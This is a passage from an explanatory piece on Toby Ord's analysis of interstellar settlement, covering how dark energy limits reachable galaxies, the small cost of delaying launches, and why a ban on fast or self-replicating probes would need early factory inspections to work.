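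This all depends on what dark energy is, because it drives the acceleration. Ord assumes it stays constant, as the standard theory of cosmology says, but notes that some evidence casts doubt on that theory. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a ship could reach, and perhaps no distance would put settlers permanently out of range.

### When a launch ban would have to begin

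Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. But a dissident who had to wait even a century would die without having left.

If an authority did want a ban, the pursuit table suggests that it could limit the ban to fast ships. It might let a ship leave for Proxima at 10% of the speed of light if it was confident of having a ship five times as fast within 34 years. The ban on faster launches would have to be in force before anyone could make one, because five months is too little time to build a pursuer from scratch.

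Fast launches would at least be hard to hide. Inspectors could look for large solar collectors, enormous lasers and antimatter factories. Governments would have another reason to monitor this equipment, because a five-kilogram probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 650 megatons of TNT and could be aimed at a city.

A slow launch would be much easier to miss. Suppose a probe weighs 100 kilograms, including fuel, and travels at 10% of the speed of light. About eight kilograms would be left for the replicator, and the launch would take roughly as much energy as a large power station produces in three years. A rich settlement could store that much energy without attracting attention, and somebody building a fast pursuer decades later wouldn't know the probe had been launched.

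So a ban that began only once fast ships existed might come too late. To be reliable, it would have to start as soon as somebody could build a small replicator that works in space. Inspectors would need to find a machine weighing a few kilograms before it left the workshop, rather than detect its launch. For that they would need access to the islanders' factories, which the islanders have already refused.
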